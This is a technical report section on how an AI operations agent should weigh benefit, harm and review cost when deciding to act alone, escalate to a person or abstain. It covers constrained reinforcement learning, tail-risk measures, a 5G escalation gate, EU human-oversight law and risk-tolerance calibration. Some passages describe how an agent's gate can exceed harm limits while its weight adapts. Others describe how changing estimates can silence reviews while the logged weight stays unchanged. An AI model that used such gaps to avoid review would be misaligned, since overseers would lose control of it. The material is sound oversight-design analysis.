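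A fixed weight and a fixed limit have different effects when the number of incidents changes. Suppose each of the four incidents happens twice in one night. With λ fixed at 1.5, the agent acts alone in all cases of incidents 1 and 2, and the added harm doubles from 400 dollars to 800. With a limit of 500 dollars, the agent can act alone in both cases of incident 1 but only one of incident 2, and the value of λ that matches the limit rises from 1.31 to 3. A fixed limit therefore sends a larger share of incidents to the engineer on busy nights, when she has the least time for them.

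### When the agent cannot toss a coin

Restarting a payment service at random one time in sixteen would be hard to defend to an auditor. If the agent must treat identical incidents identically, a fixed λ can produce only five totals for the night's added harm: 0, 100, 400, 2,000 or 2,800 dollars. Any λ below 1.31 leads to at least 2,000 dollars of added harm, which exceeds the 1,000-dollar limit. Any λ above 1.31 keeps the added harm to 400 dollars or less, leaving at least 600 dollars of the limit unused.

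Here the unused allowance doesn't reduce the gain, because no better yes-or-no plan fits under 1,000 dollars. It would reduce the gain if the limit were 1,700 dollars. The best plan without randomness would then be to act alone in incidents 1 and 3, which gains 2,700 dollars and uses the whole limit. No weight λ produces this plan, because any weight low enough to permit acting alone in incident 3 also permits it in incident 2. A fixed λ gains at most 1,500 dollars within the limit. The lowest ceiling on the gain from the Lagrangian is about 3,206 dollars, and mathematicians call the difference between this ceiling and the best plan's 2,700 dollars a duality gap.

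The gap matters less when each incident is small compared with the limit. If the organisation sets one limit of 50,000 dollars for a hundred such nights, the agent can act alone every time incidents 1 and 2 occur and in six of the hundred payment restarts, which uses 49,600 dollars of the limit without any randomness. The operator still needs a rule for choosing the six, but real restarts differ in their risks and benefits, so a suitable λ would usually separate them.

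### Learning the weight from repeated decisions

So far each incident has been independent, but a restart tonight may leave the service more fragile tomorrow. A Markov decision process describes such a situation by the system's current state, the actions available in it and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. A policy specifies what to do in every state. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) treats the version with limits, in which the best policy π solves

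$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t B_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t H_t\Bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

$B_t$ and $H_t$ are the benefit and harm at step $t$, and the discount factor γ makes later steps count for less.

The Lagrangian works here too. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at each step. Any method for unconstrained problems can then search for the best policy. The paper cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap. That result doesn't contradict the example with a limit of 1,700 dollars, because policies in this theory may randomise.

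Nobody needs to know the right λ in advance. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the standard update:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\bigl[\lambda+\eta\,(J_H-\varepsilon)\bigr]_+$$

$J_H$ is the expected harm of the current policy, and the step size η determines how quickly λ responds. The weight λ rises while expected harm is above the limit and falls when it is below, and the plus sign means λ never goes below zero. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) applies the same kind of update to teams of agents that share one limit.

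Suppose the four incidents recur every night, the limit is 500 dollars, λ starts at zero and η is 0.0002 per dollar. On the first night the agent handles all four alone, which adds 2,800 dollars of expected harm, so λ rises by 0.46. After four nights λ reaches 1.52, and the agent stops restarting the payment service on its own. The expected harm is now 400 dollars a night, so λ falls by 0.02 a night until it drops below 1.31. The agent then restarts the payment service alone once, and λ jumps by 0.30. This cycle repeats every sixteen nights with one unreviewed restart each time, which matches the best plan without choosing at random.

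But the first four nights add 9,600 dollars of expected harm, while the limit allows only 2,000. The agent never makes up for this excess, though averaged over a year it comes to only about 20 dollars a night. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may break its limits while λ is still adapting, and that the method does not replace a hard safety filter. Starting with λ at 8 would avoid the early excess, but the agent would then ask about everything for the first twenty nights.

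Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes more cautious updates. It predicts how each policy change would affect expected harm and cuts back changes that would break the limit. Its predictions can still be wrong, so an operator would do better to learn λ in a simulation or from past incidents than on a live payment service.

Some limits are impossible to keep, however cautious the agent is. If asking about every incident already causes more harm than ε, λ rises every night indefinitely, and the agent becomes ever more reluctant to act.

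### A gate for a 5G network

*Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (Kourtis and Xilouris, 2026) derives a gate from limits of this kind. The gate handles decisions in a mobile network, such as which neighbouring cell should take over a phone's connection, or whether the network has broken a service agreement. A small, fast model chooses an option and gives a probability $m$ that the choice is right. The gate then carries out the choice, escalates the decision to a larger language model, or abstains by applying a safe default. The calculation would be the same if the gate escalated to a person instead.

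The gate minimises the cost of escalation under two limits, one on the average loss from its decisions and one on the share of missed deadlines. Each limit has its own multiplier. If the larger model's speed is unrelated to whether it is right, the three options are worth

$$V_{\text{act}}=m-\beta,\qquad V_{\text{abstain}}=0,\qquad V_{\text{escalate}}=F(\pi-\beta)-\mu(1-F)-\kappa$$

β is the accuracy that an action needs to be better than the default. $F$ is the probability that the larger model answers in time, and π is the probability that it is right. μ is the price of a missed deadline (not the weight on review cost, as elsewhere in this report). κ is the cost of an escalation divided by λ, the multiplier on the risk limit. A tighter risk limit raises λ and so makes escalation look cheaper compared with a mistake.

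As an invented example, suppose β is 0.8, μ is 0.5 and κ is 0.02, and the small model is 60 percent sure while the larger one is right 90 percent of the time. Acting is then worth −0.2. If the larger model answers in time in 95 percent of cases, escalating is worth 0.05 and is the best option. If it answers in time in only 50 percent of cases, escalating is worth −0.22, and the gate should apply the default.

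Kourtis and Xilouris prove that the gate should never escalate if the larger model cannot answer in time, or if its accuracy is no higher than the greater of the small model's accuracy and the threshold β. The gate then acts above a threshold and otherwise applies the default. This is Chow's rule with doing nothing in place of rejection. On their hardware, a one-second deadline left the larger model time to write 41 tokens (pieces of words), but its shortest answer was 45 tokens, so the gate could not escalate decisions that the network needed that quickly.

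A replay of 3,645 decisions tested the escalation rule, using the measured speed and accuracy of both models. The baseline escalated whenever the larger model was likely to meet the deadline. The new rule changed nothing with the original deadlines of 0.1 to 1 second or with deadlines twice as long. With deadlines sixty times the original length, it reduced the rate of violations from 0.068 to 0.044 while escalating an average of 14.2 decisions. All of those were about broken service agreements, the one kind of decision on which the larger model was more accurate.

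Fourteen escalations probably don't explain most of the improvement. If the rates cover all 3,645 decisions, there were about 87 fewer violations, and most of that reduction must come from decisions that the baseline passed to a less accurate model but the new rule didn't. An organisation that pages engineers about every uncertain case might gain in the same way if it stopped paging them about the cases they judge badly.

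A third version of the gate had the fewest violations at every deadline because it abstained more often. At the longest deadlines it decided 62.9 percent of cases, compared with 86.1 percent for the new rule with the original threshold for acting. When Kourtis and Xilouris set the penalty for a missed deadline to zero, the gate escalated a few decisions and received the answers too late.

The risk limit also held only for familiar questions. Kourtis and Xilouris set the thresholds so that the gate should act and be wrong in at most 5 percent of decisions. This required at least 19 labelled examples of each kind of decision, because with fewer, even a perfect record would be too little evidence. On familiar questions, the two specially trained models were wrong in 2.4 to 6.0 percent of decisions, and the values above 5 percent were within sampling error. But when they asked one of these models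 for the busiest neighbouring cell instead of the best one, it nearly always gave its old answer, and the gate let it act on a wrong answer in 80 percent of cases. The model was as confident as before, so only a check on the type of question would have prevented this. The network had no real radio and the correct answers came from the simulator's rules, so it is unknown how the gate would perform in a live network.

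### Why an average can hide a disaster

A limit on expected harm can allow a small risk of disaster if the average harm stays low enough. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing payment records worth two million dollars raised the expected harm of a restart from 2,000 dollars to 4,000. A limit of 5,000 dollars per restart would permit the restart with or without that risk.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome instead of the average:

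$$\Pr(\text{damage}>\$100{,}000)\le\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

This rules out the restart that can destroy records, because it causes more than 100,000 dollars of damage one time in a thousand. But a chance constraint limits only how often damage exceeds that amount, so it treats a loss of 20 million dollars the same as a loss of two million. Once a loss is certain to exceed 100,000 dollars, the constraint gives the agent no reason to keep it small.

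Conditional value at risk is the average damage in the worst cases, for example the worst 1 percent. Without the risk to the records, the worst 1 percent of restarts each do 20,000 dollars of damage, so the conditional value at risk is 20,000 dollars. With that risk, a tenth of these restarts do two million dollars of damage and the rest do 20,000, for an average of 218,000. The expected harm only doubles, but the conditional value at risk rises almost elevenfold. If the records were worth 20 million dollars, it would be about two million.

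Both measures depend on events that are often too rare to appear in the log, so estimates have to come from other sources, such as tests on a copy of the system or engineers' judgement. In their survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose chance constraints for agents that run networks and cloud services. They ask for the probability to come from a stated set of incidents, with an independent check of what counts as a violation. They prefer fixed limits where those are available.

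Tail measures also complicate the gate. One λ can weigh the risk of each incident separately because expected harms add up across incidents. But the conditional value at risk of two restarts combined is usually less than the sum of their individual values, so a gate that adds them up will be too cautious. Researchers have adapted the methods for learning λ to these measures. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about limits that hold in every state instead of on average, cites work on both chance constraints and percentile risk.

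An easier precaution is to set separate limits for different kinds of action, so that many harmless decisions can't offset a dangerous one. Kourtis and Xilouris, for example, halve the risk limit for the most critical traffic and double it for the least critical. Limits over a whole task need separate treatment because small risks build up from step to step.

### Rules that no benefit can buy off

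Organisations also have rules that they want the agent to follow whatever the benefit. Bilal and colleagues combine such rules with a weighted objective:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\bigl[\text{Impact}(a)+\lambda\,\text{Risk}(a)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(a,E,\Pi)=1$$

Here $g$ equals 1 only if action $a$ passes every required check and approval, given the evidence $E$ and the organisation's policy Π. An action that fails a check is ruled out, however good its weighted total.

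For a network, the checks might require that certain machines can always reach each other, that others never can, and that some traffic always passes through a firewall. Bilal and colleagues want these conditions to hold throughout a change, because reaching a correct final configuration can require an unsafe intermediate one. For a cloud service, they suggest capping the number of users an action may affect and requiring that critical services stay reachable. They present the formulas as proposed, untested templates. They note that a check covers only what it models, so it can pass a harmful change if its information is out of date.

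The best argument for such rules is that they don't depend on estimates of benefit and harm, which an attacker or a mistake can distort. A gate that weighs the two is most likely to approve a bad action when it has overestimated the benefit. There is also a moral argument that the organisation's benefit may be a poor justification for the risk to the customer, since the customer whose payment record disappears gets none of the money that the unreviewed restart saved.

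The argument against such rules is their cost, which we can calculate from the price of risk. Suppose a rule requires approval for incident 2, moving traffic to a spare server. The organisation loses 900 dollars of benefit but frees 300 dollars of its harm allowance. It can use that allowance for payment restarts, which yield 1.3125 dollars of benefit per dollar of expected harm. The net cost is 900 − 300 × 1.3125, or about 506 dollars a night. That is about 185,000 dollars a year, with no change in total expected harm.

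Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule forbids moving payment traffic without approval and another forbids leaving payments down for more than fifteen minutes. If payments go down and nobody answers the agent's page, it will have to break one of them. A rule also cannot forbid every chance of harm, because every action carries some. It has to forbid recognisable kinds of action, so it will also stop harmless cases.

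Mandatory approval therefore suits actions that are hard to undo and can wait, such as deleting old backups, better than restarts during an outage.

### Legal duties of human oversight

The law can impose such rules. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

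Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for requiring approval for only some actions. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A person must also be able to intervene, however large the expected benefit. A stop button is of little use for an action that finishes in a second, so approval beforehand may be the practical way to comply when actions are fast and irreversible.

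These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

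Many agents that repair computer services may not fall under Article 14. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component, which under the 2026 regulation doesn't include systems meant solely for service efficiency or automation. An agent that only shortens an online shop's outages is probably outside the category, but one that protects people or property from an electricity supply failure may be in it.

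Whether mandatory oversight reduces harm is less certain. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one commentator complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. The commentator adds that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they often can't tell how a model reached its result. The low catch rates of reviewers who approve coding agents' actions support this objection. A legal duty can ensure that someone is able to stop the agent, but it reduces expected harm only if that person notices when to stop it.

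## How the weights express an organisation's risk tolerance

In the restart example, the agent acts without asking at λ = 1, pages the engineer at λ = 2 and does nothing at λ = 10. The fault is the same each time, so what happens to the customers' payments depends only on the weight. Someone in the organisation has to choose that weight and be able to explain the choice.

### What a weight of one means

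A risk-neutral team considers only the average outcome. If it has priced all the harm in money, λ is 1, and a dollar of expected harm cancels a dollar of expected benefit. Raphaelson (2024), in *Incorporating Risk Tolerance and Simple Optimization into the RDF*, a contractor's report for California's utility regulator, lists seven risks that each have an expected loss of 1,000 dollars, from a certain loss of 1,000 dollars to a one-in-ten-million chance of losing ten billion. A risk-neutral organisation regards all seven as equally bad. An organisation that would accept the certain loss but not a 1 percent chance of losing 100,000 dollars is risk averse.

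Raphaelson measures an organisation's aversion to a risk by how much the organisation would pay to remove it. If it would pay 100 dollars to remove an expected loss of 60 dollars, its λ for that risk is 100/60, or about 1.67.

A λ above 1 can also make up for harm left out of the damage estimate. The 20,000 dollars of damage in the example came from 400 corrupted payments that cost 50 dollars each to fix. If each one also costs the company 75 dollars in complaints and lost customers, the full damage is 50,000 dollars. A team that counts only the repairs will still make the right decision if it sets λ to 2.5, but the gate will apply the same 2.5 to harms with no hidden cost, such as wasted computing time. It is better to add the missing 75 dollars to the cost of each corrupted payment and use λ only for aversion to risk.

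Only the ratios between the weights affect the decision. Multiplying the benefit, harm and review terms all by ten leaves the best option unchanged, so the formula gives benefit no weight of its own. Raising the weight on review cost, μ, from 1 to 5 has the same effect as raising the cost of a page from 300 dollars to 1,500.

The value of λ also depends on the units used to measure risk. If a gate counts corrupted payments instead of dollars, the equivalent of λ = 1 is 50 dollars per payment. A team that copies another team's λ without checking the units may end up with a very different policy.

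### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in *Guide 73* (2009), defines risk appetite as the "amount and type of risk that an organization is willing to pursue or retain". It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or stakeholder to bear the risk left after treatment in order to achieve its objectives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), adapts the definition of tolerance but drops the condition that the risk has been treated. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

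For a gate, appetite is the more natural guide to λ because it concerns how much risk the organisation will take on in return for a benefit. The limit ε is more naturally guided by tolerance, which concerns the risk that remains after review and the fixed rules have been applied. The California regulator defines tolerance as this kind of limit, the maximum residual risk that an organisation or its stakeholders will accept. A limit also implies a weight, through the shadow price described in the previous section.

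An organisation's risk appetite can differ by type of risk. An online shop may be relaxed about slow pages but very cautious about payments, so it needs a separate weight for each. Some designers of gates call λ an appetite, while others call it a tolerance.

### Asking for an exchange rate

The most direct way to set λ is to ask the person responsible about a concrete trade, since few managers have a feeling for whether λ should be 1.5 or 3. In the restart example, one could ask, "Would you wake an engineer and let the outage run ten minutes longer to cut the chance of corrupted payments from one in ten to one in fifty?" A manager who agrees is giving up $2,100 of benefit to avoid $1,600 of expected harm, so her λ is at least 1.31.

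The interviewer then lengthens the delay until she hesitates. If she hesitates at 15 minutes, she is giving up 3,000 dollars (300 for the page and 2,700 for the delay), and her λ is about 1.9.

People often answer the same question differently when the wording changes, so it is worth putting the trade to the manager in a second way, as yearly totals. With fifty such faults a year, she would accept 750 more minutes of outage and fifty pages in return for four fewer batches of corrupted payments. If she accepts one version and refuses the other, she should resolve the difference before anyone programs the answer into a gate.

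### Risk aversion as a curve

With a single exchange rate, a dollar of expected harm counts the same whether it comes from a small loss or a ruinous one. A utility function replaces the constant rate with a curve. Raphaelson traces the idea to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 discussed a coin-tossing game that most people would pay only a dollar or two to play, even though its expected payout is infinite.

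Decision analysts often use exponential utility, which has one parameter, a sum of money $R$ that they call the risk tolerance. $R$ is roughly the largest sum for which the organisation would accept an even chance of winning $R$ or losing half of $R$, so a more risk-averse organisation has a smaller $R$. It is not a ceiling on losses, nor is it the readiness to bear risk that ISO calls risk tolerance.

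To use the curve in the gate's formula, we can apply it to the harm alone. A possible loss $L$ with probability $p$ then weighs as much as a certain loss of

$$W=R\,\ln\bigl(1-p+p\,e^{L/R}\bigr)$$

For a firm with a risk tolerance of 1,000,000 dollars, a 10 percent chance of losing 20,000 dollars has a weight of about 2,018 dollars, slightly more than the average loss of 2,000. For a firm with a risk tolerance of 10,000 dollars, the weight is about 4,940. If the agent asks, the engineer catches enough errors to cut the chance of damage to 2 percent, which lowers the weight for both firms. The value of each option is its benefit minus the weight and, if the agent asks, minus the cost of paging the engineer.

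| Risk tolerance $R$ (dollars) | Weight of harm, acting | Weight of harm, asking | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2,018 | 404 | 3,382 | 2,896 | Act |
| 10,000 | 4,940 | 1,202 | 460 | 2,098 | Ask |
| 5,000 | 9,250 | 3,642 | −3,850 | −342 | Do nothing |

The decision changes from acting to asking when $R$ falls to about 33,000 dollars, and from asking to doing nothing at about 5,300.

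At a risk tolerance of 10,000 dollars, the curve multiplies the expected harm by 2.5 for acting and by 3.0 for asking. No single λ reproduces both, so a fixed weight only approximates risk aversion. When the loss is small compared with $R$, the multiplier is close to

$$\lambda\approx1+\frac{(1-p)\,L}{2R}$$

It is higher for asking because the damage is less likely, which makes $1-p$ larger.

The size of the loss matters much more. With the same $R$ of 10,000 dollars and a 10 percent chance of damage, the multiplier is 1.05 for a loss of 1,000 dollars, 2.5 for 20,000 and 7.7 for 100,000. If the operator sets λ to 2.5 because it suits the restart, the gate will give too much weight to small losses and too little to large ones. Using a higher λ for larger possible losses fixes most of this and keeps the formula simple.

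If we apply the curve to the harm alone, we leave out the fact that a restart that does damage also fails to end the outage. If we apply it to the whole result at $R$ = 10,000, asking is worth about 1,550 dollars and acting about minus 2,093. The gate should still page the engineer. But if nobody is available to answer, it should leave the fault alone, whereas under the simpler calculation it should restart the service.

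### How much risk a company can bear

Howard's *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988) gives rules of thumb for the risk tolerance $R$, based on a few oil and chemical companies. In these companies, $R$ was about 6.4 percent of sales, 1.24 times net income, or 15.7 percent of equity (the value of the owners' stake). By these ratios, a company with sales of 100 million dollars, net income of 5 million and equity of 40 million would have an $R$ of 6.2 to 6.4 million. The sample was small and came from heavy industry, so the ratios are only a starting point for a software company or a bank.

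Even so, they show that financial risk aversion is a poor reason to page someone about the restart. For the company just described, the multiplier on 20,000 dollars of damage is about 1.001. The gate starts to ask a person only when $R$ falls to about 33,000 dollars, which under Howard's sales rule corresponds to about half a million dollars in annual sales. A company that small is unlikely to lose 200 dollars a minute when its payments stop.

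A larger company that wants to set λ to 2 for this restart therefore needs another reason, such as harm to customers that it has not counted. It may also find that the number reflects the manager's own position, since a corrupted batch of payments could damage her career without visibly affecting the company's accounts.

The company's risk tolerance matters more for rare disasters. The one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying payment records worth two million dollars has an expected harm of 2,000 dollars, but it counts as a harm of about 2,350 dollars for a company with an $R$ of 6.3 million and about 6,370 dollars for one with an $R$ of 1 million.

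### Error budgets

Many teams that run online services have already agreed how much failure they will accept. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes the error budget, the amount of unreliability a service may have over a period. If the target is 99.5 percent availability over 30 days, the budget is 216 minutes of outage. Developers can release new versions until the budget is used up, and then releases stop until the service is back within its target.

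A team can set aside part of this budget for damage done by its agent. At 200 dollars a minute, a bad restart that costs 20,000 dollars equals 100 minutes of outage. Acting instead of asking therefore adds eight minutes of expected damage. If the agent's share is 40 minutes a month, it can restart the service five times without asking, and after that it must page the engineer. The team could also raise λ gradually as the agent uses its share, for example from 1 to 2 by the time half is used.

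The team should keep λ at 1 or above even when the budget is full. Otherwise the gate will give damage no weight until the budget is nearly used up, even though corrupting customers' payments does as much harm at the start of the month as at the end.

Unless the agent has its own share of the error budget, the budget gives no reason to set λ above 1, because a minute lost to the original fault uses as much of it as a minute lost to a bad restart. On average, acting saves 27 minutes of outage and does damage equivalent to ten minutes, so a team that forbids restarts because its budget is nearly gone may use up the rest faster. The budget also covers only what the team measures, so a service that corrupts payments can stay within an availability target if it answers every request on time.

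### Inferring the weight from past decisions

An organisation that has never discussed λ can still infer a range for it from past decisions. If a team always pages the engineer about the payment restart, and the estimates in the example are right, its λ is between 1.31 and 8.25. Other decisions can narrow the range. If the team also pages her when she has already been up twice and a page costs 1,500 dollars, its λ must be between 2.06 and 5.25.

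Past decisions may also contradict each other. In the previous section's examples, letting the agent restart the database without asking makes sense only if λ is below 0.5. If a team allows this but pages someone about the payment service, no single λ fits both rules. The team may be worried about something in the payment system that it left out of its estimates, or it may never have compared the two rules.

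Mistaken estimates can look like aversion to risk. If the team believes that a bad restart does 40,000 dollars of damage, then at λ = 1 acting is worth 1,400 dollars and asking is worth 2,500, so a risk-neutral team pages the engineer. An observer who puts the damage at 20,000 dollars would wrongly conclude that the team's λ is above 1.31. Inferring a team's risk tolerance from its choices therefore requires knowing the estimates it used.

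Even an accurately inferred λ reflects only how the team used to act. If the team paged someone about everything because its old repair scripts were unreliable, an agent using that λ will be similarly cautious, even though it may not need to be. Inferring λ this way is more useful for checking a weight that someone has stated than for choosing one.

### A policy that shares authority

Three designs from 2026 use weights of this kind, though their tests relied on simulations, recorded data or mock tools. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) describes a policy that divides authority between an AI system and an established procedure. A share α of the final recommendation comes from the AI and the rest from the procedure. This works for investments, where 60 percent of a portfolio can follow the AI's advice, but not for actions such as a restart, which can't be partly carried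 out.

The policy uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the state of the market as new evidence arrives. It then chooses α by weighing expected return against four penalties, for operational risk, uncertain beliefs, departure from the established procedure, and the cost of intervention. Dixon derives the penalties from limits, as in the previous section, and calls the organisation's choice of weights its "governance appetite".

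The main weight multiplies α by a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

$$\text{BaR}=U\,(1+D)\,L$$

$U$ is the uncertainty of the policy's beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, $D$ is how much those beliefs have just changed, and $L$ is the expected loss given those beliefs. If the policy becomes certain that the market is in its worst state, $U$ is zero and this penalty disappears, however large the loss. The weight therefore sets only how cautious the policy is about uncertainty, and the separate penalty for operational risk has to cover known dangers.

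Dixon varied this weight in a replay of historical market data with stored AI outputs.

| Weight on Belief-at-Risk | Average authority given to the AI | AI advice rejected | AI advice approved | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.746 | 2.0% | 34.2% | 0.625 |
| 1.0 | 0.675 | 3.0% | 25.3% | 0.498 |
| 1.5 | 0.620 | 4.2% | 20.3% | 0.441 |
| 2.5 | 0.539 | 6.2% | 15.6% | 0.393 |

Making the weight five times larger reduced the AI's authority, as intended, but only by about 28 percent. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability, fell with every increase in the weight. Following the AI alone would have given a ratio of about 1.56. When Dixon degraded the AI's outputs, the policy did better than the AI alone, with a ratio of 0.99 against 0.83. The benefit of caution therefore depended on the quality of the AI, which an organisation may not know when it chooses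 the weight.

In simulations, the policy beat five simpler rules in three of four conditions. But Dixon scored them all on the objective that the policy is designed to maximise, which favours the policy. None of the tests used a live system.

### A weight for choosing tools

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses the weight λ to decide which tools an agent can see at each step. The system looks for the lowest-scoring sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal. Each tool adds one point plus λ times its risk, which is 0 for reading, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for actions such as deleting files or sending money.

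Suppose the agent can reach the goal in one high-risk step or in four safe ones, and the system chooses the route with the lower score. At λ = 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4, so the system chooses the risky one. At λ = 1, the risky route scores 5, so the system chooses the safe one. Only the product of λ and the risk score matters, so doubling every risk score and halving λ leaves every route's score the same.

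Iyer and Babu call λ an "operator-chosen risk appetite" and suggest that a personal assistant might use a lower value than a finance agent. A higher λ therefore means a smaller appetite for risk. They keep the risk scores fixed, so an operator can adjust λ to match the organisation's caution without reclassifying every tool.

In the tests, λ affected how useful the agent was but not how safe it was. A separate rule hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool until the agent is authorised to use it, and no unauthorised tool became visible at any λ tested. At λ = 0.5, however, the system often planned a risky shortcut that this rule then blocked, and the agent completed 89 percent of tasks, compared with all of them at λ = 2. An operator who lowered λ to 0.5 hoping to complete more tasks would therefore have had the opposite result.

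The benchmark was synthetic, with simulated tools and an agent that followed fixed rules. Iyer and Babu also ran it with seven commercial and open models, but only at λ = 2, so those runs don't show how real models respond to a change in the weight.

### A planner for dementia care

Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, describe a planner for people who live at home with dementia. If a medication device has no record of a dose, for example, the planner might propose a reminder, a call to a relative or a professional review. It first discards every action that fails a check on consent, authority or data quality. It then ranks the rest by

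$$B-\lambda_H H-\lambda_W W-\lambda_U U$$

where $B$ is the benefit to care, $H$ the potential harm, $W$ the work of coordination and $U$ the unresolved uncertainty. This is close to the gate's formula, with workload in place of review cost and a separate charge for uncertainty.

The weights are part of the service's policy, and the language model cannot change them. The weight $\lambda_H$ reflects risk tolerance and dominates when the possible harm is severe, as it would under exponential utility. The weight $\lambda_U$ rises when the evidence is old or contradictory. Raising it could count the same doubt twice if the estimate of harm already includes that doubt.

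Medda and Gong tested the system on 18 scripted cases with mock tools and no patient data. It handled all 18 correctly, while one simpler system handled two and another handled one. But the scripts fixed the proposed actions in advance, and they did not vary the weights. The results therefore support the checks and the record-keeping, but do not show whether the weights would rank actions well.

### Whose tolerance counts

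The company that sets λ may not bear all the harm. Suppose a bad restart does $20,000 of damage, of which customers bear $15,000, and the company counts only its own $5,000. With a stated λ of 2, it acts as if it had counted all the damage with a λ of 0.5, so it lets the agent restart the service without asking. Medda and Gong see a similar problem in care, where saving staff an hour may mean an extra hour of unpaid work for a relative. They recommend recording who bears each burden and who receives each benefit.

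After a gas explosion in San Bruno in 2010, California's regulator began to require formal risk assessments from gas and electricity companies. In 2016 it found that the companies' models contained no explicit risk tolerance. Raphaelson reports that the wildfire plans of 2022 and 2023 had the same omission, and that none of them adequately explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

In an invented example in the report, a set of safety measures cuts the average risk from 1,364 dollars to 718, and the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes from 4,716 to 2,095. These measures are enough for a risk-neutral organisation that accepts an average of up to 800 dollars, but not for one that accepts only 700 dollars on average and 1,800 in the worst 5 percent.

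Raphaelson argues that companies should use the risk tolerance of California's residents, because if each company chose its own, people's safety would depend on where they lived. Regulators, companies and public-interest groups would set the standard in workshops, which Raphaelson expects to take 12 to 18 months or longer. In the meantime, each company would state and justify the tolerance it already uses.

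This only partly answers the objection. Residents disagree, and those who live near forests face more fire risk than others whose bills fund the same safety work, so any single standard will be too lax for some and too expensive for others. An online shop can't hold public workshops about restarts, but it can count its customers' losses in full and have someone outside the operations team approve λ.

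### Harms that resist pricing

Utility companies put a monetary value on harms that have no market price, though many people think this is wrong. Raphaelson reproduces sample figures from a 2024 filing by PG&E, a large Californian utility, which counts deaths and injuries in "equivalent fatalities" and values each at 15.23 million dollars. The company then multiplies the total by a risk-aversion factor, which is a λ that grows with the size of the disaster. The factor is 1.80 for an accident with five equivalent fatalities and 3.50 for one with 14.

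Defenders of putting a price on lives point out that a company with a limited safety budget can't avoid weighing lives against money. If it buries one power line and leaves another above ground, its choice implies a value for the lives at risk, and people can at least challenge that value if it is stated. This argument is persuasive for spending decisions but less so for an agent's actions, which an organisation can often forbid. For example, Medda and Gong's planner has no tool for changing medication, so it can't do so however large the estimated benefit.

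An organisation can also keep a separate limit for each kind of harm. Raphaelson suggests that California could set tolerances for safety, reliability and money, each in its own units. Nobody then has to convert a death into dollars, but the organisation still has to decide which limit to relax when an action would reduce one kind of harm and increase another.

### Weights chosen to fit the decision

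Someone who has already settled on a decision can look for a weight that supports it. Raphaelson describes a set of safety measures that cost 100 dollars and reduce average risk by 80 dollars. Their benefit-to-cost ratio is 0.8, below the usual minimum of 1. Adjusting the same reduction for risk aversion raises the ratio to 1.5, and counting only the worst outcomes raises it to 3.2. Raphaelson warns that adjusted ratios like these could justify almost any project, and would rather leave the benefit unadjusted and accept a ratio below 1.

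Accepting a ratio of 0.8 is mathematically the same as setting λ to 1.25. But everyone can see a single threshold that applies to every project, whereas an adjustment inside each project's benefit is easy to miss.

Raphaelson also argues that an explicit standard moves the debate from individual projects to the standard itself. For a gate, this means choosing λ before looking at particular incidents and using it for all of them. Iyer and Babu log λ with every run, so a later reader can see whether someone changed it.

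Even when λ is fixed, someone can change the agent's behaviour by adjusting the estimates. Suppose λ is 2, the agent pages the engineer about every payment restart, and a manager wants fewer pages. If the manager lowers the estimated chance of damage from 10 to 5 percent, the value of λ above which the agent asks rises from 1.31 to 2.75, and the pages stop. The logged λ would still be 2, so an auditor has to compare the estimated chance of damage with how often restarts actually went wrong.

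## Risk that builds up over many actions

A gate with a sensible weight and accurate estimates can still allow too much risk if it judges each action alone. An agent that moves a service to new servers may take a hundred actions in one task. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx9.5\%$$

A gate that allows any action with less than a 1 percent chance of harm would run all hundred without asking.

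To keep the risk of the whole task at 1 percent with an equal split, the gate can allow each action a risk of only 0.01 percent. This works even if the actions aren't independent, because the chance that at least one goes wrong never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. But it is hard to show that an action is that safe, because by the earlier rule of three divided by the number of clean attempts, an operator would need about 30,000 clean attempts. An equal split also uses the allowance poorly, since reading a log needs almost none of it and switching customers to the new servers may need most of it.

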